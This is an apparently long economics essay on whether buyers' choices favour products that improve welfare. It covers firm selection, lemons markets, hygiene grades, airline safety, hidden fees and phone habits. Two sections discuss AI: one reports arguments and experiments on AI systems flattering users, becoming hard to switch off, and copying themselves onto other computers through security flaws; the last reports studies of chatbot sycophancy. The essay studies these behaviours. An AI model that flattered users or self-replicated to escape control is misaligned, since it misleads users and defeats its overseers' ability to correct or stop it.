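A number *r* describes how much people want the goods together. The further it falls below zero, the more the goods resemble left and right shoes, which are of little use separately. Firm 1's share in the next period is

*R* × (*q₁*ʳ⁻¹ + 0.1*q₂*ʳ⁻¹) / (*q₁*ʳ + *q₂*ʳ).

The factor after the multiplication sign is the amount firm 1 reinvests per dollar it spent on inputs. The firm grows if this factor is above 1.

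With *r* = −3, the efficient share for firm 1 is about 53%. Suppose it starts slightly too large, at 60%. The formula gives shares of 40%, 81%, 33%, 91% and 51% over the next five periods. When firm 1's share is 91%, the economy makes about 0.91 of the first good and 0.18 of the second, although people want them in nearly equal amounts. The glut drives down firm 1's price, and its share falls. The owners foresee these losses, but each can invest only in their own firm. If people can more easily use one good in place of the other, so that *r* is above −1.49, the swings die out and the economy reaches the efficient point.

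A second example is stronger evidence against the idea that the best firms win. Blume and Easley add two firms that waste inputs, meaning that some combination of firms 1 and 2 could always make more of both goods. When people want the goods in nearly fixed proportions, with *r* below about −7.6, the two wasteful firms survive and firms 1 and 2, the efficient ones, disappear. An entrepreneur who enters a market of wasteful firms with firm 1's better technology can start with a third of all the capital and still lose it. If firms 1 and 2 merged, they could drive the wasteful firms out, because a single owner would divide the money between them sensibly. As separate firms, each makes too much of one good and then too little, and the losses in bad periods use up its capital.

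These examples use invented numbers and leave out a good deal. Real firms can borrow, and many can store a glut until the price recovers. Blume and Easley show that the argument that market selection leads to efficiency is invalid, even when customers make no mistakes and no one outside the sale is harmed. Firms grow by retaining profits, which reflect what buyers wanted last time, and that may be a poor guide to what buyers will want after the firm has grown. Blume and Easley do not show that actual markets behave this way, or how much welfare would be lost if they did.

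### What investors add

Capital markets are the obvious remedy, since investors with foresight would not put money into a firm just before a glut. Blume and Easley find that if all investors forecast correctly, money goes only to the firms with the best returns, and the economy is in competitive equilibrium from the start. But selection plays no part in this result, because wasteful firms never open.

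If investors disagree about the future, some may fund wasteful firms, which last as long as their backers have money, so selection works on investors. In one example, a capitalist always puts 87.5% of his savings into one good technology and the rest into one only 80% as productive as an available alternative. His rival forecasts the prices that would hold if everyone were rational. The rival ends up with all the wealth only if he starts with more than about 99.94% of it. Otherwise the two can share the market indefinitely, because the rival's forecasts are wrong as long as the mistaken investor still affects prices. An investor who correctly predicted everyone else's mistakes would do better, but Blume and Easley doubt that a theory of competition should assume such an investor exists.

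Later work gave a more favourable result under stricter conditions. According to Blume and Easley's survey, if people are equally patient and can trade claims on every possible event, the investors who survive are those with correct beliefs. If some risks cannot be traded, optimists may bid up asset prices until rational investors prefer spending to saving, and the rational investors' wealth then dwindles. Under uncertainty, maximising profit also does not ensure a firm's survival. Dutta and Radner, whose work the survey describes, found that a firm that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps too small a reserve and will eventually go bankrupt after a run of losses.

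These results weaken the view that customers control the market. Investors can keep a firm open for years while customers refuse to pay what its product costs to make, and they can fail to fund a firm that customers would have liked. Investors will eventually want a firm to have customers, but they select firms for their own return.

### Breeding AI for customers

The debate about selfish AI is partly about what customers can select for. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) lists traits that would help an AI system spread, including being useful to its user and merely appearing useful. A system also lasts longer if it is so embedded in a company's daily work that switching it off is inconvenient. Hendrycks points out that products already spread in such ways, as when competitors copied TikTok's short, addictive clips.

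His best example on welfare is how developers train AI. People reward the answers they think are right, so when they are misinformed, they reward answers that agree with their mistakes. This can produce systems that tell users what they want to hear, even if the systems have no hidden motive. This kind of training raises perceived value whether or not it raises true value.

Hendrycks also argues that firms will relax the limits they put on AI agents. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one allowed to break it when the profit exceeds the expected fine, so the second will generally outcompete the first. This holds if nobody can tell the two apart, but customers will pay for limits they can see. A bank that cannot raid its depositors' accounts attracts more deposits than one that can, so it would lose business by giving itself that option.

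Hendrycks's definition of selfishness makes his conclusion easier to reach than it looks. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread, often at others' expense, even if the system has no selfish intent. But a system may spread fastest by serving people well. To show that customers lose, Hendrycks needs cases in which harming them is profitable. Flattery and addictive design are such cases, but they do not show that harming customers is usually more profitable than serving them well.

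In *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS in April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control. This is close to the distinction between domestication and going feral, but they find breeding less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or wool, which did not help the animals escape control, while developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape. Customers add to this pressure whenever they choose the more capable system.

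Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that ability does not bring a desire to escape. Chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may have access to a company's email and bank account. But it does show that a system can become more capable without becoming more rebellious, at least when its task is narrow.

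Müller and his colleagues objected that even if AI companies breed their systems for docility, downstream platforms may select for engagement, and markets may reward an early release over a safe one. Boudry answers that this is still domestication, since thousands of farmers with different tastes also bred crops and dogs. He writes that systems built to hold people's attention may do harm, "just as tobacco companies have designed cigarettes for maximum appeal and addictiveness", but that the harm comes from human intentions such as making a profit.

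This is a good answer to the claim that AI is already evolving blindly, but it also supports most of the case against consumer choice. People controlled every stage of the cigarette's development, customers chose it freely, and it killed a great many of them. If sellers set the criteria and want profit, customers are protected only as far as profit depends on their welfare.

In July 2026, PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's criticism together with *Reply to Boudry*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders worked under the same limitation for millennia. The limitation is more serious for customers than for developers, because a fault that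 appears once in a million uses will hardly affect sales.

Müller and his colleagues also think that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people. Boudry replies that a deployed language model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, since its future spread does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. That may be true of a single conversation, but if users prefer flattering answers and developers train the next model on those preferences, flattery spreads from one model to the next. Boudry himself describes current systems as obedient and helpful "to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic". He attributes this to pressure from companies, regulators and consumers, which means that customers helped to make these systems pleasant in ways that are sometimes bad for customers.

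The rest of the exchange concerns AI that has no customers. In their reply, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and copied themselves onto other computers by exploiting security flaws. They want regulators to act before the danger is certain. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of coal. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

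For AI that people do buy, it would help to know which traits are spreading and why. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records, as breeders do, of changes to a system's instructions, memory, tools and reward models. They also propose that assessors identify what selects among the variants, and name engagement and market performance as possible pressures. With such records, an assessor could check whether a trait spread because it helped users or because it kept them from leaving.

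## The case that rules decide whether choice serves welfare

In the packaging example, the useless change was more profitable than the real improvement only because buyers did not see what they were getting. If they had seen it, the packaging change would have lost $0.20 per unit and rivals would have copied the improvement, even with the same firms, customers and desire for profit.

This suggests a third view, that neither side is right about markets in general. Buyers' choices favor products that improve welfare when law and institutions let buyers see quality, make sellers pay for harm, and keep rivals in the market. When one of these conditions fails, the same choices can favor products that don't. People who hold this view treat the assumptions of the first welfare theorem as conditions for lawmakers to create, not as a description of existing markets.

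### How good products disappear

George Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained what can go wrong when sellers know more than buyers. His main example was used cars, "lemon" being American slang for a bad one. Suppose that equal numbers of people own good, middling and bad cars, and that every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. In thousands of dollars:

| | Good | Middling | Bad |
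|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price the owner will accept | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Worth to a buyer | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Gain from a sale | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If buyers could tell the cars apart, every car would sell, and selling one of each would create a gain of 4. Since buyers cannot, they pay no more than a car is worth on average, which is (12 + 7 + 3)/3, or about 7.3. Owners of good cars want at least 10, so they keep them. Buyers realise this and lower their offers to the average of what remains, (7 + 3)/2 = 5. Owners of middling cars want 6, so they withdraw too. Only the bad cars sell, and the gain falls from 4 to 1.

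In Akerlof's own, harsher version, the quality *q* of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *q* to its owner and 1.5*q* to a buyer. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* are willing to sell, so the average car on offer has quality *p*/2 and is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer. That is always less than the price, so no cars sell.

These buyers estimate the average quality correctly, and nobody sells them a bad car at the price of a good one. The market still favors bad cars, because a seller who offers a better car cannot get a higher price for it. More suspicion would not help buyers, since their suspicion drives the good cars out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which gave Akerlof a share of that year's Nobel prize in economics, thought the article was probably the most important ever written on the economics of information.

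### What each kind of rule repairs

Disclosure addresses buyers' ignorance directly. An inspector's grade on every windscreen restores the full gain of 4 if the grade is accurate and buyers look at it.

Liability makes sellers pay when a product falls short or hurts someone. Suppose every owner sells at 12, the price of a good car, and must refund the difference if the car turns out to be worth less. The owner of a middling car refunds 5 and keeps 7, and the owner of a bad car refunds 9 and keeps 3. Both do better than they would by keeping the car, so every car sells and the gain is again 4. This works even if buyers know nothing about cars, but it requires a court that can establish what the car was worth and a seller who still has the money.

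A minimum standard bans products below some level of quality, but it does not always increase the gain. If a regulator bans the bad cars, the rest are worth 9.5 on average. Owners of good cars still want 10, so only middling cars sell. The gain is 1, the same as before the ban, and people who would have been content with a cheap car can no longer get one. If the regulator also bans the middling cars, the good cars sell and the gain is 2. Standards make most sense when buyers could not use a grade even if they had one, as with aircraft wiring.

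Disclosure does little for people outside the sale, and liability helps them only if they can identify the culprit and afford to sue. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou proposed a tax on the harm instead. If a Pigouvian tax equals the external cost *x* of each unit, a seller must charge at least *c* + *x* to stay in business. Buyers who judge correctly will pay that only if the product's true value *v* is at least as high, so for every sale

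*v* − *c* − *x* ≥ 0.

The official who sets the tax has to know the size of the harm, which economists have measured for some pollutants, but can leave buyers to decide whether to buy the product and factories to decide how to clean up. A firm that finds a cheap filter pays less. The tax also relies on buyers judging products correctly, since people who overrate a product, as they did product B, may keep buying it.

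Competition law covers the remaining condition by stopping firms from excluding their rivals or buying them up. Some remedies don't require legislation. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem. A hotel chain has reason to keep its rooms clean even in a town its guests will visit only once, because guests who have a bad night there may avoid its hotels elsewhere. But a guarantee depends on a court to enforce it, and a brand protects customers only against faults they eventually notice.

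### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County provided the best-known test of disclosure. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display the grade from their latest health inspection in the window. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but diners could not easily learn what they found.

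In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared inspection scores, sales tax records and hospital admissions before and after the rule took effect in January 1998. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned on average 5% more than they would have with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Diners' moves to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the fall, so Jin and Leslie concluded that the restaurants themselves had become cleaner. The conditional view predicts this result, since the new information had made cleanliness profitable.

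The result on illness did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995. Data going back to 1983 showed that southern California had just had the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history, which peaked in 1994, so admissions were already falling when the cards arrived. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading rules, and found the same apparent effect there. The original analysis had assumed that foodborne illnesses and other digestive disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but they moved in opposite directions. Once Ho and colleagues accounted for this and the outbreak, they found no evidence that the cards had reduced illness.

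Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles did fall compared with northern and central California. They conceded that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the grades might have had benefits outside the county. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, found this implausible, partly because southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles. Benefits spreading from Los Angeles should also have appeared first and been largest there, but the supposed effect appeared across the region at once and was equally large throughout. The main source of the outbreak seems to have been a single large egg ranch. In response, the ranch pasteurised its eggs, and the state expanded its egg-quality programme and required salmonella testing and vaccination.

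Handan-Nader and Ho make the stronger case. If they are right, production standards on egg farms, which diners never saw, probably did more for people's health than the grade cards in restaurant windows. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but the finding on scores is now harder to interpret. Scores can rise because kitchens get cleaner or because inspectors grade more generously, and Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to rule out the second explanation.

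Other evidence is mixed. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that inspectors were too inconsistent with one another for New York's grades to be reliable. But Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that compared salmonella infections in the city with those in the rest of the state and concluded that grading helped reduce them.

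Some cities in Los Angeles County were slow to require restaurants to display their grade cards, so restaurants there could choose whether to do so. Jin and Leslie found that scores improved almost as much in these cities as where display was compulsory. In theory, every restaurant with an A will display it, diners will then think worse of restaurants with no card, and those with a B will display theirs to avoid being taken for a C. A trusted grade in a standard format might therefore be enough, without compulsory display. But Jin and Leslie warned that these restaurants may have improved because they expected display to become compulsory.

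### Who made flying safe?

Market optimists and regulators both claim airline safety as a success. Boudry and Friederich argue that competition helped because passengers cared most about safety. They say airlines publish their safety records and investigate every accident, and a careless airline risks ruin. They cite Pan Am, whose security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. But those settlements came from liability law, not from passengers switching airlines. Boudry and Friederich also credit better engineering and national and international regulation.

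The economist Ian Savage finds that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality they sell. Passengers would find claims about safety hard to check, because crashes are rare. Suppose a careful airline has a fatal crash once in ten years on average and a careless one once in five. Over five years, the careful airline has a 39% chance of at least one crash, and the careless one has a 37% chance of none. Passengers who relied on five-year crash records would often choose the more dangerous airline.

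Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, measured how passengers and shareholders respond to crashes. Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs but not the loss of customers, so losing customers is what should discipline a careless airline. Crashes had little or no effect on demand before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and Borenstein and Zimmerman found only weak signs of an effect afterward. Shareholders lost an average of about $4.5 million per accident, which was small compared with the total cost to society. In a crash that killed 100 people, that loss would come to $45,000 per death.

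Later cases are mixed. Zotova (2017), in *Post-crash airline pricing*, found that after Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed, the airline's fares fell relative to its competitors' for only the first few months. But Southwest Airlines estimated a loss of $100 million in passenger revenue after an engine exploded in 2018 and killed one passenger, according to an article published by INFORMS (2020), the professional society for operations research. That is a severe penalty for one death, and the case for consumer choice would be much stronger if passengers always reacted this strongly.

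Deregulation gives the optimists their best evidence. After airlines became free to set their own fares and routes, travel increased greatly, and the Cato Institute reported that safety had improved. The Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* called the safety issue a red herring that suited people who wanted less competition. But Congress had deregulated fares and routes, not safety, and the Heritage Foundation wanted the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to enforce the safety rules strictly and impose tough penalties. The record therefore shows that flying can become safer under fierce price competition when a regulator sets minimum safety standards, but not what would happen without a regulator.

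The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the minimum fails. It was already Boeing's best-selling jet when one crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. A second crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, and the crashes killed all 346 people on board. A single faulty sensor could cause new flight-control software to push the nose down, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals. Buyers did not know about this fault, so it had not affected their choice. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), competition made matters worse because pressure to match the Airbus A320neo led Boeing to cut costs.

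*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) blamed both the FAA and Boeing. The FAA and Boeing maintained that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. The staff took this as proof that the regulations were flawed, since a compliant aircraft had crashed twice. Passengers may have done little to avoid the aircraft. *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, a 2020 MIT thesis, found no statistically significant avoidance in bookings, though it examined only two routes.

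Liability took longer but cost Boeing far more. La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026) reports that juries awarded $28.45 million to one victim's widower in November 2025 and $49.5 million to another victim's family in May 2026. CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026) reports that a Chicago jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations employee in August 2026. Boeing settled nearly all the other suits confidentially. Even allowing for inflation, these awards are far above $45,000 per death.

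No study separates the effects of choice and regulation on airline safety, but passengers' choices probably contribute less. Passengers usually react to a crash too weakly and too briefly to give airlines a financial reason to do much more maintenance, whereas inspections and training requirements apply during the long periods between crashes. Choice still has some effect across the industry, because people who are afraid of flying can drive or stay at home. Careful airlines therefore have reason to want a regulator who is strict with careless ones.

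### Regulators and voters face selection too

The committee's staff described the FAA's failure as "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument for this idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), claiming that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule gives ten firms $10 million each and costs 100 million customers $2 each. Customers lose twice what the firms gain. But no customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $2, while every firm will hire a lobbyist, so politicians gain more support than they lose by siding with the firms.

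One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not approved a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. So before deregulation, the law kept rivals out of the market, when under the conditional view it should let them in.

Stigler's argument belongs to public choice theory, which assumes that people in politics follow their own interests much as buyers and sellers do. Voters have less reason than shoppers to be well informed, because a shopper who misjudges a toaster has to live with it, while one vote hardly ever settles an election. Rules can therefore spread because they sound good. After Jin and Leslie published their study, nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading. Officials or commentators cited the study's finding on illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified,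 but nobody re-examined the finding for nearly 15 years.

Selection can also make rules too strict. The public blames officials for an accident at a reactor they approved, but rarely for the smoke from a coal plant that runs because nobody built the reactor. Boudry and Friederich cite analysts who think that nuclear safety rules became excessive and held back nuclear power, which limited how much it could reduce air pollution and climate change. Capture in Stigler's sense would not explain such rules, because the reactor operators bore much of the cost.

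Stricter airline rules could have a similar effect. One calculation in a Cato Institute article assumes that new rules raise fares by 10% and that some travellers then drive instead. They drive an extra 33 billion miles a year, and about 240 more people die on the roads, almost 70% of the number killed in the two MAX crashes. The result depends heavily on how many people would switch to cars, but a regulator who counts only plane crashes will miss these deaths.

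Defenders of the conditional view can reply that no market runs without rules. Even a government that declines to punish fraud influences which products win, so the public-choice objection is an argument about which rules to prefer. Capture is less of a danger when a rule leaves officials little discretion, as with a fixed tax per ton of pollution. Liability has another safeguard, because jurors aren't seeking future jobs in the industry they judge. After the MAX crashes, courts made Boeing pay for harm that the FAA had failed to prevent. It helps to have several kinds of rule, enforced by people who are unlikely to fail in the same way.

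This reply can make the conditional view impossible to disprove, because anyone can credit good rules when a market works and blame missing ones when it doesn't. Defenders of the view therefore have to say in advance which condition is missing and what will improve once a rule supplies it. Jin and Leslie's study was a fair test of this kind, even though part of the result did not hold up.

For some products, it is hard to say in advance what a rule should require. Boudry and Friederich point out that regulators of nuclear reactors can focus on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant. General-purpose AI has so many uses, and could cause harm in so many ways, that regulators may not be able to list the dangers beforehand.

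## Whether people buy what is good for them

Rules can require sellers to tell buyers what they are getting and to pay for harm, but people may still want things that are bad for them. The first welfare theorem takes preferences as given, so it does not address this problem. John Kenneth Galbraith thought economists had no right to ignore it, because producers create many of the wants they satisfy.

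### Wants that sellers help to create

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) attacked the idea that wants stay just as urgent no matter how much people own. He conceded that nobody can prove hunger hurts more than envy of a neighbour's new car, but he thought it mattered where a want comes from.

Galbraith argued that people's wants depend on the production that satisfies them, and he called this the dependence effect. To illustrate it, he imagined a man whom demons fill with a new passion every morning, sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for chamber pots. If the demons come uninvited, the man does well to find the goods that quiet them. But if he cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stir them up, he might ask whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons". The demons stand for advertising and the wish to keep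 up with the neighbours.

His objection affects how economists count gains. Suppose an advertisement makes a contented man want a watch enough to pay 10 for it, and he buys it for 7. His consumer surplus is 3, which measures his gain compared with wanting the watch and going without, not compared with never having wanted it. He may have been just as happy before he saw the advertisement. The watchmaker earns the same profit whether or not the man is happier than he was then.

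Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961), placing him in a long line of critics who claimed that production was a solved problem and only distribution remained. Hayek accepted that people learn most of their wants from others, beyond basics such as food and shelter, but argued that learned wants can still be important. Nobody would want novels if nobody wrote them, but that doesn't show novels are worthless. He also denied that any one producer determines what people want, because each is only one influence among many, including its rivals' advertising.

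Hayek is right that the origin of a want does not determine whether satisfying it does any good. But this also means that satisfying a want is not good merely because someone has it. People acquire a taste for novels and a craving for cigarettes in much the same way, by seeing others enjoy them, yet many smokers later regret starting and few keen readers do.

The dispute therefore depends on evidence about particular products. Friedman rejected Galbraith's complaints about the industrial system because he thought the underlying hypotheses had failed when economists tested them. But those hypotheses were very broad, and later researchers have tested narrower ones.

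Some defenders of markets claim only that outsiders judge buyers' interests worse than buyers do. Mises Wire's *Central Planners Don't Know What's Best for You* replies to two evolutionary biologists, Heather Heying and Bret Weinstein, who complain that markets sell short-term gratification. It repeats Hayek's doubt that a government could know enough to improve on people's choices, as well as the public-choice worry about special interests. It also points out that gyms compete with pizza chains for the same money, so the market serves long-term aims as well as short-term ones.

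This is a good reason not to overrule buyers, and the evidence on gifts and food parcels supports it. But the essay itself describes the market as "agnostic" about whether the things people want are good for them. Gyms, for example, also collect fees from members who don't go. The argument is also weak against measures that leave the decision with the buyer, such as showing a fee before payment or giving people a way to limit their own spending.

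### Why competition leaves hidden fees in place

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why competition can fail to correct buyers' mistakes, even when there are many firms and advertising is free. An honest firm may not win customers by exposing its rivals' tricks.

Suppose a hotel room costs 100 to supply. The hotel also charges 20 for an extra, such as parking or a telephone, that costs it nothing to provide. Half the guests are naive. They do not think about the extra when they book, and they end up paying for it. The other half are alert and avoid the fee by taking a taxi or bringing their own phone, an inconvenience equivalent to losing 5.

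The average guest pays 10 in hidden fees, so a hotel can break even by charging 90 for the room, and competition drives the price down to that level. A hotel with no hidden fees has to charge 100 to break even.

| | Hotel with a hidden fee | Honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised price | 90 | 100 |
| Full cost to a naive guest | 110 | 100 |
| Full cost to an alert guest | 95 | 100 |

Naive guests would save 10 by moving to the honest hotel, but they see only the advertised prices and stay where they are. Alert guests stay too, because 95 is less than 100. If the honest hotel advertises its rival's fee, a naive guest who reads the advertisement becomes alert and does best by staying at the first hotel and avoiding the fee. The advertisement saves that guest 15 and earns the honest hotel nothing. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing".

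The first hotel has no reason to tell its guests either. It loses 10 on every alert guest and makes 10 on every naive one, and it cannot turn away the alert guests because it cannot identify them when they book.

The result depends on the share of naive guests. Let that share be *n*, the fee *a*, the effort of avoiding it *e*, and the cost of the room *c*. Competition sets the room price at *c* − *na*, so an alert guest bears *c* − *na* + *e*. This is less than the honest price *c* whenever

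*n* > *e*/*a*.

Here *e*/*a* is 5/20, so hotels can keep hiding the fee if more than a quarter of guests are naive. If only a fifth were naive, the room would cost 96, and alert guests would bear 101, counting the effort of avoiding the fee as 5. A hotel charging 100 with no hidden fee could attract them. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, hotels then advertise the fee and cut it to 5, which is too small for anyone to bother avoiding, and the room costs 95.

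Competition does stop hotels from profiting from the trick, and all the money goes to alert guests through the lower room price. An official looking for excess profits would find none, even though naive guests end up 15 worse off than alert ones. The waste is smaller, averaging 2.5 per guest, since half the guests each spend effort worth 5 avoiding something that costs nothing to provide.

The model works only if some guests never think about the fee. If all guests did, they would assume that a hotel that hid its charges had high ones, just as diners may suspect a restaurant that displays no hygiene grade. Such ignorance seems common. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey for the British Treasury in which half the respondents had no idea what their bank charged for common services. They also cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought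 the machine, although ink could cost ten times as much as the printer over its lifetime. These figures show that the ignorance exists, but they do not show that the curse of debiasing sustains it.

A rule that made every guest notice the fee before booking would bring *n* to zero, and an AI assistant that cancelled hidden fees might have a similar effect. But an honest competitor cannot profitably lower *n*, which is a serious problem for the claim that competition protects buyers from their mistakes.

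### Using a phone more than one wants to

Naive guests do not know what they will pay, but many people know they will use their phones too much and do it anyway. Economists say people have a self-control problem when they consume more of something than they would have chosen in advance. Habit makes this worse if using a product today makes people want it more tomorrow.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, measured both effects in a randomised experiment. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

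To measure habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the control group. After the payments stopped, their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the next three weeks and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Without habit, it should have returned to normal at once.

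To measure self-control, the researchers let some participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Someone with no self-control problem would have little use for such a limit. Nobody paid participants to set limits, yet 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Participants' app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks, so they were willing to pay for a product that restricted their use of other products.

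Allcott and colleagues then used a model to estimate that, without self-control problems, use would fall over the long run by 48 minutes a day, or 31%. This is more than the 22-minute drop from the limits because using less also weakens the habit. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants were volunteers whom the researchers had guided through setting limits during a pandemic. The estimated effect grew when the researchers weighted the sample to look more like the American population.

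Individuals varied widely around this average. *Digital addiction* (2026), the researchers' later brief for the Brookings Institution, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. A single limit for everyone would therefore restrict many people who already use their phones as much as they want to.

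People can use a product too much and still be better off with it. In the brief, Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems with social media at $4.62 per person over three weeks. With 48 minutes of unwanted use a day, that is about 28 cents per hour. The loss is small because people get some enjoyment from the extra minutes, though not enough to justify the time. Across all American users, the loss is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of the consumer surplus from individual platforms range from $50 billion to over $300 billion. The surplus estimates rely on how much money people say they would accept to give up a platform, and they include people who use social media only because others do.

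The effects on wellbeing were modest too. Participants who received payments scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of wellbeing, mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly, and neither did overall wellbeing in the group with time limits. The average adult in this experiment seems to have chosen roughly the right thing, but about a third too much of it. Short videos have become much more common since 2020, and the experiment included no children.

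The demand for limits partly supports the argument about gyms and pizza, since firms sell apps that delay or block access to other apps. But these apps help only people who recognise the problem, and participants kept underestimating their future use by about 4%, even after reminders of their past use. Users can also override most built-in phone limits immediately. A platform that earns money from attention has little reason to improve these limits, although lawsuits may give it one. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

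### Chatbots that agree with their users

Someone who gets bad advice from a chatbot may never find out, especially if it is the advice they hoped for, whereas someone who has scrolled for too long can see that from the clock. AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how common sycophancy is in 11 leading AI models. When asked for advice, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Some of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

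Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had judged them wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of what participants had done.

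Participants who received support rated themselves 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 25% more in the real ones. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing, respectively, to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Participants often described it as "objective" or "fair".

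There are two reasons for caution. First, making amends also benefits the other person in a quarrel, so when users become less willing to apologise, part of the loss falls on that person. Second, Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot only with a disapproving one, because they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some participants may therefore simply have disliked criticism.

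*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, addresses the second problem. In the study, 500 people talked to three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed with them, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the one that challenged them tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. Many people therefore chose the chatbot they wanted for reasons other than the quality of its advice.

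In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who used the flattering chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but did not spend less time with other people. In another test, with 1,099 people, participants who had a single conversation with the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to the neutral one. Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite rather than the flattering one making them more stubborn.

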